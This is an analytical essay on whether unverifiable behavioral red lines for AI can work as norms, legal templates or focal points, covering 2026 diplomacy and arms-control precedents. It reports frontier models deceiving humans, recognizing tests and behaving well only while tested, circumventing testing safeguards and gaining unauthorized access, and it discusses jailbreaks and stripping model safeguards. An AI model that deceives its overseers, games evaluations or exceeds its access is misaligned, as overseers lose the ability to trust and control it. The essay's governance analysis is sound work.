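# Unverifiable behavioral red lines for AI: the case for them as norms and focal points, and the case against

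## What behavioral red lines for AI say, and why outsiders cannot check them

A behavioral red line for artificial intelligence is a prohibition on something an AI system does or can do, such as deceiving the people who oversee it or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed a list of such prohibitions in 2024, and since 2025 a civil-society campaign has pressed governments to agree on some of them internationally. One government can rarely verify that another is keeping such a ban. In arms control, verification means procedures that let one party to an agreement detect, with known confidence, whether another is breaking it, and nobody has such procedures for most behavioral red lines. Some people still favor a ban because they expect it to work as a norm (a shared expectation about proper conduct that discourages violations even where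 no one inspects), as a text that national lawmakers can adopt, or as a focal point (an option each government chooses because it expects the others to choose it). Opponents expect signatories to trust their rivals more than the evidence warrants and to trade accusations that nobody can settle.

### The wording

Later proposals repeatedly refer to a list of red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 technical and governance experts signed the list in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

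IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. The line on weapons forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The line on deception forbids a system to be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its likelihood or ability to cross any of the other four lines. The remaining three forbid a system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, to take actions that unduly increase its power and influence, and to be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive. They presented it to senior Chinese officials at the meeting that produced it. *Scientists Call For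 International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a notice on the site of the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the officials responded with enthusiasm. This is the scientists' account, and the response did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

The wording of each red line determines what an inspector would have to find. The deception and cyberattack lines concern what a system is *able* to do, so a system can breach them before it has deceived or attacked anyone. The weapons line requires a comparison, because "substantially increase" means an increase over what the same people could have done without the system, and a graduate student in virology could already do more than a layman. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and other contributors include advice on weapons of mass destruction among their candidate lines, but acknowledge that it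 is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The deception line also protects the evidence for all the others, since a system that crosses it gives its overseers a false picture of whether it has crossed the rest.

A use red line, by contrast, prohibits people or states from doing certain things with AI. The standard example is nuclear launch. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A behavioral red line might require a model to refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, no matter who asks or how cleverly. The World Economic Forum contributors use surveillance to illustrate the difference. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance, whereas a behavioral line would forbid an AI agent to spy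 through webcams even where spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. They add that use lines usually work through penalties after the fact, as other laws on human conduct do, while behavioral lines can also take the form of design requirements that a developer must meet before release.

In practice, behavioral lines and use lines overlap. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign begun in September 2025 and managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, list weapons assistance under AI behaviors but phrase it as a ban on *deploying* systems that facilitate weapons development. Such phrasing is hard to avoid because an AI system cannot sign a treaty. A behavioral line in an international agreement is in effect a promise by each state that no developer in its territory, including its own laboratories, will build or run a system that does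 the forbidden thing. The distinction also doesn't determine which lines outsiders can check. The nuclear promise is a use line, yet whether a state has kept it depends on arrangements inside a secret command system.

### Why another state cannot confirm compliance

Older agreements often covered physical things that inspectors could locate and measure. The campaign's organizers point out that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared stockpiles. An AI model, by contrast, is a large file of numbers that its owner can copy at will, and its behavior also depends on the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, and any training it has had since it was last inspected. Two identical copies will behave differently if one runs behind filters that block dangerous requests and the other does not. An inspector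 who found the file would therefore still not know whether there had been a violation.

The inspector would therefore have to establish how the system behaves, which is hard even for the developer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site that supports the campaign, says that developers of many current language models probably cannot show that their systems will not cross a given line. One reason is that nobody can trace well enough why such a model produces a particular output. Another is that these models learn by imitating human writing, and imitating people accurately does not guarantee safe behavior. So a foreign government that demands proof of compliance is asking for something the developer does not have.

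Developers do have test results, but these show only what a model did under test. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After ten thousand clean trials, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and a system that handles ten million conversations at that rate would cross the line 3,000 times. Even this bound holds only if the trials resemble the conversations that the system will later have. They may not, because people who want a forbidden answer search for unusual phrasing that gets past the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The OECD.AI post rightly concludes that statistical error bounds are not enough against such a directed search. Finding no jailbreak in a month of trying is some evidence that none is easy to find, but a larger team might still find one in a year.

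The problem gets worse if models behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that highly concerning tests had shown frontier models could deceive humans and understand when they were being tested (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). Two months later, a group of national leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of Finland, that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards. These are statements by a well-placed scientist and by politicians with advisers, and neither includes a figure for how often this happens. They support the view that a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks, but they don't establish how much weaker.

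A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much for verification in particular. By Bayes' rule, a passed test multiplies the odds that a system is compliant by the ratio

P(pass | compliant) / P(pass | violating).

If, hypothetically, compliant systems pass a test 99% of the time and violating systems pass 10% of the time, the test is informative. A compliant system is 9.9 times as likely to pass. If violating systems recognize the test and behave well during it, so that 95% of them pass, that ratio falls to about 1.04 and the inspector learns almost nothing. The red line against deceiving regulators is the extreme case, since a system that can consistently mislead its regulators will pass their tests, more or less by definition. Verification requires a confidence level, which an inspector cannot state without knowing how often violating systems pass.

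The argument so far applies to a domestic regulator with full access. A foreign inspector also depends on the host to identify the system in use, and the host can present a well-behaved model while running a different one elsewhere.

Even if the inspector finds a system that gives competent help with dangerous pathogens, that may not be a breach either, because the same work serves defense and offense. To test whether commercial models can assist a bioweapons program, a government needs people who write dangerous questions, people who can grade the answers, and quite possibly a model with its safeguards removed. The same people and model could help a government that wants the weapon. Similarly, an attacker could exploit the software flaws that a system finds for engineers to repair.

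How much room this leaves depends on the drafting. The IDAIS signatories wrote of "actors" without exception. The World Economic Forum contributors wrote of "malicious actors", and the OECD.AI post describes a model refusing detailed help to "an unauthorised user". The narrower versions are more realistic, since no government with a biodefense program is likely to sign the broad one sincerely. But they make a violation depend on the user's intentions, and an inspector has even less evidence about those than about the model.

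Finally, the evidence that could settle such questions is secret, often for good reasons. Model files, training data and records of what users asked are trade secrets, and in a defense ministry they are also state secrets. An inspector with enough access to examine a model thoroughly may have enough access to steal it or learn how to defeat it. The agreements of 2026 already allow for this secrecy. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security from November 2026, agreed to publish the *non-sensitive* results of their model evaluations. The first results a government would class as sensitive presumably include those on nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, which bear on the red line for weapons.

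### Rules that inspectors could check

A limit on large-scale computing looks much easier to verify than a behavioral red line. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can manufacture, and the chips are housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count chips, compare sales records with deliveries, and measure power consumption, and satellites can photograph the buildings. The IDAIS signatories asked governments to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". A second government could in principle measure compute for itself, but checking a capability threshold would again depend on testing.

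The drawback is that the amount of computing used to train a model is only loosely tied to how the model behaves. A model trained with less computing than the threshold might still help someone work with a pathogen, and running or adjusting an existing model takes far less hardware than creating one. A well-verified limit on computing could assure a government that its rival had not trained a new and much larger system, but it would not show whether the rival's existing systems deceive their overseers.

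Outsiders can also check compliance with procedural rules, such as whether a country has a law requiring testing before release, whether independent evaluators got access, and whether a developer published the report it promised. The IDAIS signatories wanted an international audit of this type. They proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether auditors find that its regulations meet the global standard. Such an audit would examine only the regulations, and a country with excellent regulations for its companies may exempt its military from them.

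Behavioral red lines also vary in how easy they are to define. The OECD.AI post contrasts a ban on power-seeking with a ban on self-replication. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer, or a request for more computing power for a harmless task, would count as power-seeking. Self-replication is easier to define because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The post recommends setting one boundary for conduct that is definitely acceptable and another for conduct that is definitely not, then narrowing the gray area between them case by case. That would help testers who have access to a system more than governments that have to judge a system they have never seen.

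A ban is unverifiable if no available procedure gives other parties a good chance of detecting a covert violation, so unverifiability is a matter of degree. Detection is most likely for models on public sale, because a foreign government can open an account and try to extract the forbidden help. A single success would prove that the safeguards failed, although no number of failed attempts would prove that they work. Detection is least likely for a system used only inside a ministry, but even there a violation can be exposed when people talk, employees defect, or the system causes an incident that its owner cannot hide. The leaders behind the September 2026 call wrote that AI systems had been exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems, and they knew this without treaty inspections.

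Small annual odds of exposure also add up. If a secret program ran a 10% risk of coming to light each year (again an invented figure), the risk over five years would be about 41%. A government weighing a violation might take that seriously, but it would give little comfort to a government relying on its rival's restraint, since exposure may come years late, and often because the harm has already occurred. Some of the Paris commitments could raise the odds of exposure. ABC Color lists confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal, and stronger arrangements for reporting serious incidents, including possible losses of control. These measures would probably work best in open societies, so the odds of exposure are likely to differ between rivals.

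### Who asks for verifiable lines

The campaigners for red lines want bans that can be checked. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* demands an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", operational and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the organization that verifies the chemical weapons ban. In their FAQ, the organizers say that any future treaty should rest on a clear list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms", and an independent body to oversee implementation. They suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the technical work. They leave the choice of particular lines to scientists and diplomats. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, as proof that rivals can reach agreement, but add that the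 later chemical convention "went further".

The campaign wants verifiable lines, but a post supporting it concedes that developers of present language models probably cannot prove compliance. The post argues that regulators should set the requirement first and let developers find a way to meet it, as nuclear regulators demand very low failure probabilities before an operator knows how to achieve them. A developer that cannot make its safety case would have to redesign the system. This policy is coherent within one country, because the regulator can withhold a license, but nobody has that power between countries. A state that doubts its rival's safety case can refuse to import the product, which matters for a commercial model but not for one that only the rival's army uses.

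That leaves open what governments should do while they have no way to verify compliance. The argument for adopting a ban anyway comes mainly from scholars of norms, international law and arms control, not from the campaigners.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The organizers of the Global Call proposed a timetable that governments have so far not followed. They wanted states to endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The summit's declaration drew 88 endorsements from countries and international organizations, but Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* describes a text built on "industry-led voluntary measures" and wider access to AI, and mentions no red lines. The campaign also wanted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, to produce an outcome document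 with a set of clear and verifiable lines. Secretary-General António Guterres appealed there for worldwide controls, and a second dialogue will follow in New York in May 2027. By the end of 2026, the organizers hoped for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed the lines and invited negotiations, or a ministerial statement that opened talks on a treaty. As of December there is no public sign of either.

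Governments have instead issued political appeals. Norway and Finland launched one on 21 September, calling for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a possible international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". That last phrase is the closest the appeal comes to a red line, but the text on the Finnish president's website names no thresholds and lists no prohibited conduct. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

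The Paris Call, issued at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted in early November, has the most subjects in common with the IDAIS list. Its signatories agreed that evaluations should pay special attention to cyber misuse, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control over AI systems. The US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting. Macron later put the number of signatories at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. They accepted a duty to evaluate and report. A developer that found its model helpful to bomb-makers would have to give the public some information about the risk, but the commitments in the press account include no agreed point at which it would have to stop.

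The summit in Barbados on 23 November went no further. Guterres closed it by asking member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wants the framework within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and the organizers had kept military uses off the agenda. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges investment in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, called it a political appeal and found no evidence of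 commitments from Washington or Beijing, though the two have set up an AI hotline.

Red lines on how AI is used are not doing noticeably better. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and on 21 November, two days before the Barbados summit, they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, in a forum where any country can block a decision. A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations on a rulebook failed.

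## The argument that a ban can restrain without inspectors

States keep many rules that nobody can force them to keep. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known explanation in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. Once enough governments have adopted it, others follow quickly, even without domestic pressure, because they want to look legitimate and don't want to stand out. Eventually the standard becomes so familiar that officials hardly consider breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that this rapid adoption seldom starts before about a third of all states have joined, and added that some states matter more than others because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

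By that measure, AI red lines have not got far. The IDAIS scientists and the organizers of the Global Call are norm entrepreneurs. By late November, only about a sixth of the UN's members had signed even the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, which prohibits nothing. The United States and China were not among the first to sign, and a norm on frontier AI would achieve little without them.

The argument for expecting more from such a norm comes mainly from the history of weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asked why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is part of the explanation, but the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. Her evidence includes officials' frustration with the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they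 would somehow have to destroy it, which they would hardly have discussed if it had not constrained them.

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) covers a norm that governments have broken repeatedly. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, when no army relied on them. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Price argues that the early ban still mattered because it marked gas as a separate category of weapon whose use needed special justification. Governments that used gas in later wars often denied it or offered excuses, thereby conceding that the rule applied to them.

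The taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons concern their use, and use is hard to hide. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, and gas leaves casualties whom doctors can examine. A ministry that asks a model to help design a pathogen leaves no comparable trace, so the record of nuclear non-use is weak evidence that AI red lines would hold without inspectors.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a state can develop them in secret. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the bans on biological and chemical weapons matter even though states have violated them. He notes that only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He infers that these weapons have probably affected world affairs much less than they would have otherwise, despite a large Soviet violation.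 He concedes in a footnote that nobody can be very sure what states would have built and used without a convention, but he thinks they would have used the weapons more, because some leaders have been willing to shock and intimidate rival countries and their own people. This is a reasonable guess, though no one can test it directly.

### What a ban costs the government that breaks it

Trager's remark about scientists suggests one way a ban can hamper a government that has decided to ignore it. Such a government has to keep its program small enough to hide. It cannot advertise the jobs, so it recruits people it already trusts, who may not be the most able. Its scientists cannot publish, which deprives them of outside criticism and removes one of the main reasons talented people go into research.

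Secrecy would probably be less of a burden for AI than for a weapons factory. A government that wanted help designing a pathogen could have a small team remove the safeguards from a model that a company had trained openly for ordinary purposes, so the expensive part of the work would be legal and public. The burden would be greater if the forbidden system needed its own large training run, and in the laboratory, where someone still has to grow and test whatever the model has helped to design.

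A ban also gives people inside a program a reason to refuse the work or report it. An engineer who objects to a project can cite the ban her government has publicly accepted, instead of appealing only to her own scruples.

How much this raises the chance of exposure depends on how many people know. If each of *n* insiders independently reports the program with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them does so is

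1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose *q* is 0.5%. The chance of exposure is then about 99% with a thousand insiders, but only about 10% with twenty. If a ban doubles *q* to 1%, the chance for the team of twenty rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and real insiders are not independent. A government picks loyal people and frightens the others, so the true chances of exposure are probably lower. Still, a ban could noticeably reduce a small team's chance of keeping its secret, though the team would remain more likely than not to keep it.

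In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unfettered use of its AI in all legal scenarios, holding to two red lines against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Fortune (2026) reports. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Both were use red lines that the company had drawn for itself, so the episode does not test an international ban. It does show that a declared line can hold under pressure, and that a company can lose business by holding it.

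An international ban might have made the refusal less damaging for Anthropic. The Pentagon asked for all *legal* uses, so its request would not have covered the two disputed uses if Congress had written a ban on them into law. A ban without legal force would have strengthened Anthropic's argument without protecting the company.

Secrecy also prevents a government from boasting about a weapon. A weapon deters only opponents who know or suspect that it exists, and leaders value the prestige of a successful program. A government that hides a biological weapon gives up the prestige and most of the deterrence, though it can still hint that the weapon exists. The effect on AI would be uneven. A state can show off a powerful model without mentioning that it also helps with pathogens. In cyberattacks, publicity already has little value, since an attacker who has found a flaw in someone's software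 does not want the owner to learn of it.

The slowest of these effects is a change in what work professionals consider acceptable. Fewer people train for a discredited specialty, and officials stop asking for it. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, argues that merely negotiating humanitarian restrictions can lower the strategic value governments see in a weapon. Its examples are landmines and cluster bombs, which armies once considered indispensable and many governments now reject. In both cases, however, the ban followed decades of visible injuries. The study found that governments have seldom banned a weapon before anyone used it, with the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers a major exception. Campaigners for AI red lines would have to build professional disapproval largely without victims to point to.

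Red lines for AI have some agreement to start from. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have quarreled in public about much else, jointly asked for laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons. But some scientists may ignore a standard that executives agree on. In September, Anthropic published a threat report with case studies of scientific researchers who had used its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*.

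### When a violation stops being worthwhile

Whether such costs prevent a violation depends on what the violator stands to gain. Let *g* be the gain from violating the ban, *p* the chance that others find out, and *L* the loss if they do, including sanctions, damaged trust and countermeasures by rivals. A government that weighs only these things expects a violation to leave it better off by *g* − *pL*. The ban therefore deters it when

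pL > g.

In an invented case, a government would gain 10 from conduct that a ban would prohibit. Without the ban, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and would lose 60 if it were, so its expected loss is 6 and it goes ahead. The ban raises the chance of exposure to 15%, because insiders are more willing to talk, and the loss to 120, because the government would be caught breaking a promise as well as running an ugly program. The expected loss is now 18, so the government does better to comply. A government that would gain 50 goes ahead with or without the ban.

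In this example, the larger loss raises the expected loss more than the higher chance of exposure does. Raising *p* alone brings the expected loss to 9, slightly too little to deter a violation, while raising *L* alone brings it to 12, which is enough. This helps the case for unverifiable bans, because their supporters cannot promise much of an increase in *p*. But *L* depends on whether other governments believe the evidence and are willing to act on it. It also depends on whether the leaders who order a violation care about a loss that may come after they have left office.

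Hiding a program reduces *g*. A government that could gain 50 from an open program might gain only 30 from a secret one. It would still go ahead, since 30 is more than 18, but its program would be smaller and less useful. This is the best reason to accept Trager's claim that a ban can matter even when a state violates it.

On the same figures, the ban changes the decisions only of governments that would gain between 6 and 18 by violating it. Those that would gain less had no reason to violate it in the first place, and those that would gain more violate it anyway. Supporters of unverifiable bans therefore need to show that a fair number of governments fall in that range, and a high compliance rate is not enough to show this.

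Trager writes that monitoring compliance with the bans on biological and chemical weapons was less essential because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had. Of the two conventions, only the chemical one includes monitoring, which he attributes to governments seeing chemical weapons as more effective on the battlefield. If he is right, governments do without inspectors mainly when they don't much want the weapon, and many would have avoided it without a ban. Statistical studies of treaties also have difficulty separating a treaty's effect from what governments would have done anyway.

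### Who gains from crossing the line

The gain from breaking a red line differs so much between red lines that a single verdict on all of them would be misleading. A developer whose own model deceives it gains almost nothing, because it is left with an unreliable product and a false picture of the risks. A government has much the same interest. In NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026), Emily Feng says China's planners want to develop and apply AI as fast as possible, but that building a model that could turn on humanity is arguably not in their interest.

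A developer in a race may be tempted to save time by skipping the months of testing that would show whether its model misleads it. Trager describes a tradeoff between safety and performance across emerging technologies, and gives the Chernobyl reactor as an apparent case of designers who put efficiency first. The time saved could well be a modest enough gain for a ban to change the developer's decision. But the threat of exposure works poorly on a developer that doesn't know it is breaking the ban, so to have much effect, the ban would have to treat failure to test as a violation too.

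An important exception is a model that misleads regulators but not its developer. The IDAIS red line on deception covers this case, since it applies to systems that mislead "designers or regulators", but a developer might gain a good deal by knowingly crossing it, because the model could get a dangerous product past the regulator. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel engines, whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted.

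Most governments also have little to gain from a model that helps terrorists. They could be the target, and an engineered pathogen might not stay in the country where someone released it. A state that tolerates such models mainly avoids the cost of policing its developers and lets its companies release products sooner. Violations are also more likely than usual to be exposed, because foreigners can test a model that is on public sale. A ban could plausibly be enough to change many states' decisions, although a state that arms militant groups abroad may calculate differently.

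Partial compliance may not achieve much. Trager notes that software spreads easily by copying, and that once a powerful actor enables a dangerous technology to spread, others will get it too. If nineteen of twenty states restrain their developers but the twentieth allows a capable model without safeguards onto the internet, a terrorist can use that model. A norm that makes such releases rarer still gives more time to build defenses.

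Even for this purpose, some supporters want verification as well as a promise. In a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for a US-China agreement to stop people from misusing AI for biological or nuclear weapons. He wanted the agreement to include international monitoring and checks at data centers, on the principle of "trust and verify".

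A state that uses AI in its own weapons program may have much more to gain. In Trager's account of autonomous weapons, for example, governments expect the weapons to become useful, partly because they may allow precise attacks while keeping operators out of danger. Some states are unlikely to accept the invasive monitoring that a ban would require, and eight years of talks had produced virtually no common ground when he wrote. He concludes that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful.

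### Amodei's proposal for Trump and Xi

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a ban of this kind in September 2026. According to an unnamed news report quoted in the hostile blog post *Silly* (2026), he hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would agree at their meeting that month to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Strictly speaking, this is a red line on use, but it overlaps with much of the behavioral red line on weapons, and violations would be just as easy to hide.

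Amodei expected a limit on the pace of AI progress to be much harder to agree on than a ban on one kind of weapon, because of the military incentives to move forward. Kornick (2026), in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War*, reports that he nevertheless suggested arms limitation talks to slow development, comparing the AI race to the Cold War. His view that a slowdown would be harder to agree on fits the compliance condition, because it would require each government to give up far more.

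He explained more clearly why he thinks China might agree in an interview with CBS News the same month, covered in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reports him saying that even the Chinese do not want bioterrorism and that it is in no government's interest. This is a good argument about terrorists, but it is less convincing about state laboratories, which a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would also cover.

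The blog's author calls the hope "national suicide" and asks how the United States would detect a violation before China used the result against it. He points out that nuclear tests were easy to detect even with 1950s technology, while developers can build and test AI behind firewalls and on isolated networks. He is right that *p* would be low, but whether that is decisive depends on *g*. The historical reason to think *g* is small is that powerful states had weapons they considered more effective. AI could weaken that reason. The three executives who appealed for legislation in June warned that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on many biotechnology questions. If such systems eventually made biological weapons easier to control, an army might want those weapons more than before.

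The proposed ban may also add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons, with or without AI. A government caught with a secret program would suffer most of the loss *L* just for violating the convention. The new ban might still reach people the convention does not, such as software engineers at AI companies, who may never have thought of themselves as weapons workers. An explicit ban would make it clear that they should refuse to strip the biological safeguards from a model for a weapons laboratory. Any effect on state programs would probably come from making these engineers more likely to object.

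In September, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but they did not announce such a ban. The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and add a channel for reporting incidents. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, people briefed on the preparations expected some talks on managing misuse of the technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

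That meeting did produce a red line of a sort on the use of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An unwritten understanding also lacks most of what makes a norm useful, because an officer or contractor who wanted to refuse an order could not quote it, and nobody outside the talks knows exactly what would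 count as breaking it.

### Whether a norm can survive hidden conduct

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work suggests a more general objection to unverifiable norms. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she argues that people follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it, and also that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. In an experiment Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009, participants divided money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done, what they had thought right, or both. When the two conflicted, participants tended to do what others had done.

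A signed red line is good evidence of what governments expect of one another, but poor evidence of what they do. If states behave at all like Bicchieri's participants, what others do will influence them more. An experiment with small sums of money is very different from a government's decision about weapons, but American opponents of restraint reason in the same way. According to Feng, Trump and his advisers fear that China might promise something, "flake out", and use the time to pull ahead.

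The compliance condition can include this fear. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a government whose rival complies and 30 to one whose rival cheats, because holding back alone means falling behind. If *b* is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating, its expected gain from violating is

10 + 20b.

With the ban in place and an expected loss of 18, the government complies as long as *b* is below 0.4. Above that, it violates, even if its rival has complied all along. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day of the September meeting, makes a related point about biological weapons, arguing that perception, not capability, may drive the risks that AI adds.

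Defenders of unverifiable norms can partly answer that a state that violates a ban in secret does not set an example, so other governments may go on believing that most states comply. Price's history fits this, since governments that denied using gas left the rule intact for everyone else. But the norm then survives partly because people overestimate how well it works, and opponents of unverifiable bans consider that mistake the main danger.

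Bicchieri's objection is weakest against the ban on models that deceive their own developers. A developer has reason to avoid such a model whatever its rivals do, although competition does put pressure on it to save time on tests. In Bicchieri's terms this is hardly a social norm, because the developer's preference doesn't depend on other people's conduct. The objection is strongest against bans on state weapons programs, where a government's restraint depends heavily on what it believes its rival is doing and where it is least able to observe the rival.

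Governments can still offer one another some evidence. They can pass laws against the forbidden conduct, penalize companies that break them, and publish test results for models on the market. After watching this for several years, a foreign government could reasonably lower its estimate of *b* for commercial developers. It would learn much less about the other side's military laboratories, unless the same laws applied to them and someone outside the ministry could enforce them.

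## The argument that a red line gives national lawmakers a model

A law against crossing a red line can be worth having even if it reassures no foreign government. A state that cannot inspect its rival's laboratories can still subpoena test results and internal messages from companies on its own territory, question their engineers under oath, protect employees who report violations, withhold licenses and prosecute. These powers overcome the obstacles that a foreign inspector faces, such as trade secrecy and a host who presents the wrong model. They do not let a regulator predict how a model will behave in every future conversation, but a regulator that can withhold a license can put the burden of showing that on the developer.

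On this argument, an agreed international red line serves as a domestic template: national lawmakers adopt its wording or categories and enforce them at home. The IDAIS signatories wanted this when they asked domestic regulators to "adopt globally aligned requirements". The argument holds only if the international text led legislatures to pass laws they would not otherwise have passed, or made national laws earlier, better or more alike.

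### How a treaty became a crime

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because it has no verification system but requires its members to legislate. Article IV, reproduced in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, describes this in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) as a positive obligation to self-enforce a negative one. He adds that the convention covers everything that happens within a member state, so it applies to private laboratories as well as army ones.

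The United States joined the convention in 1975 but passed no criminal law to implement it until May 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. The treaty clearly shaped the act. Congress named implementing the convention as one of the act's purposes and took most of the forbidden verbs from the convention's first article. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, acquires or retains a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state to do so, can go to prison for life. But the fifteen-year delay suggests that the treaty alone created little urgency. The act's other stated purpose, protection against bioterrorism, may have done more to move Congress.

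The treaty's wording also left gaps that Congress found only through experience. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Prosecutors could not easily show that he meant to use them as a weapon, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. The following year Congress tightened the rules on transferring dangerous pathogens. In 2001 it made it a crime to possess a biological agent if no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the type or quantity, so prosecutors can convict someone of that offense without proving a plan to hurt anyone.

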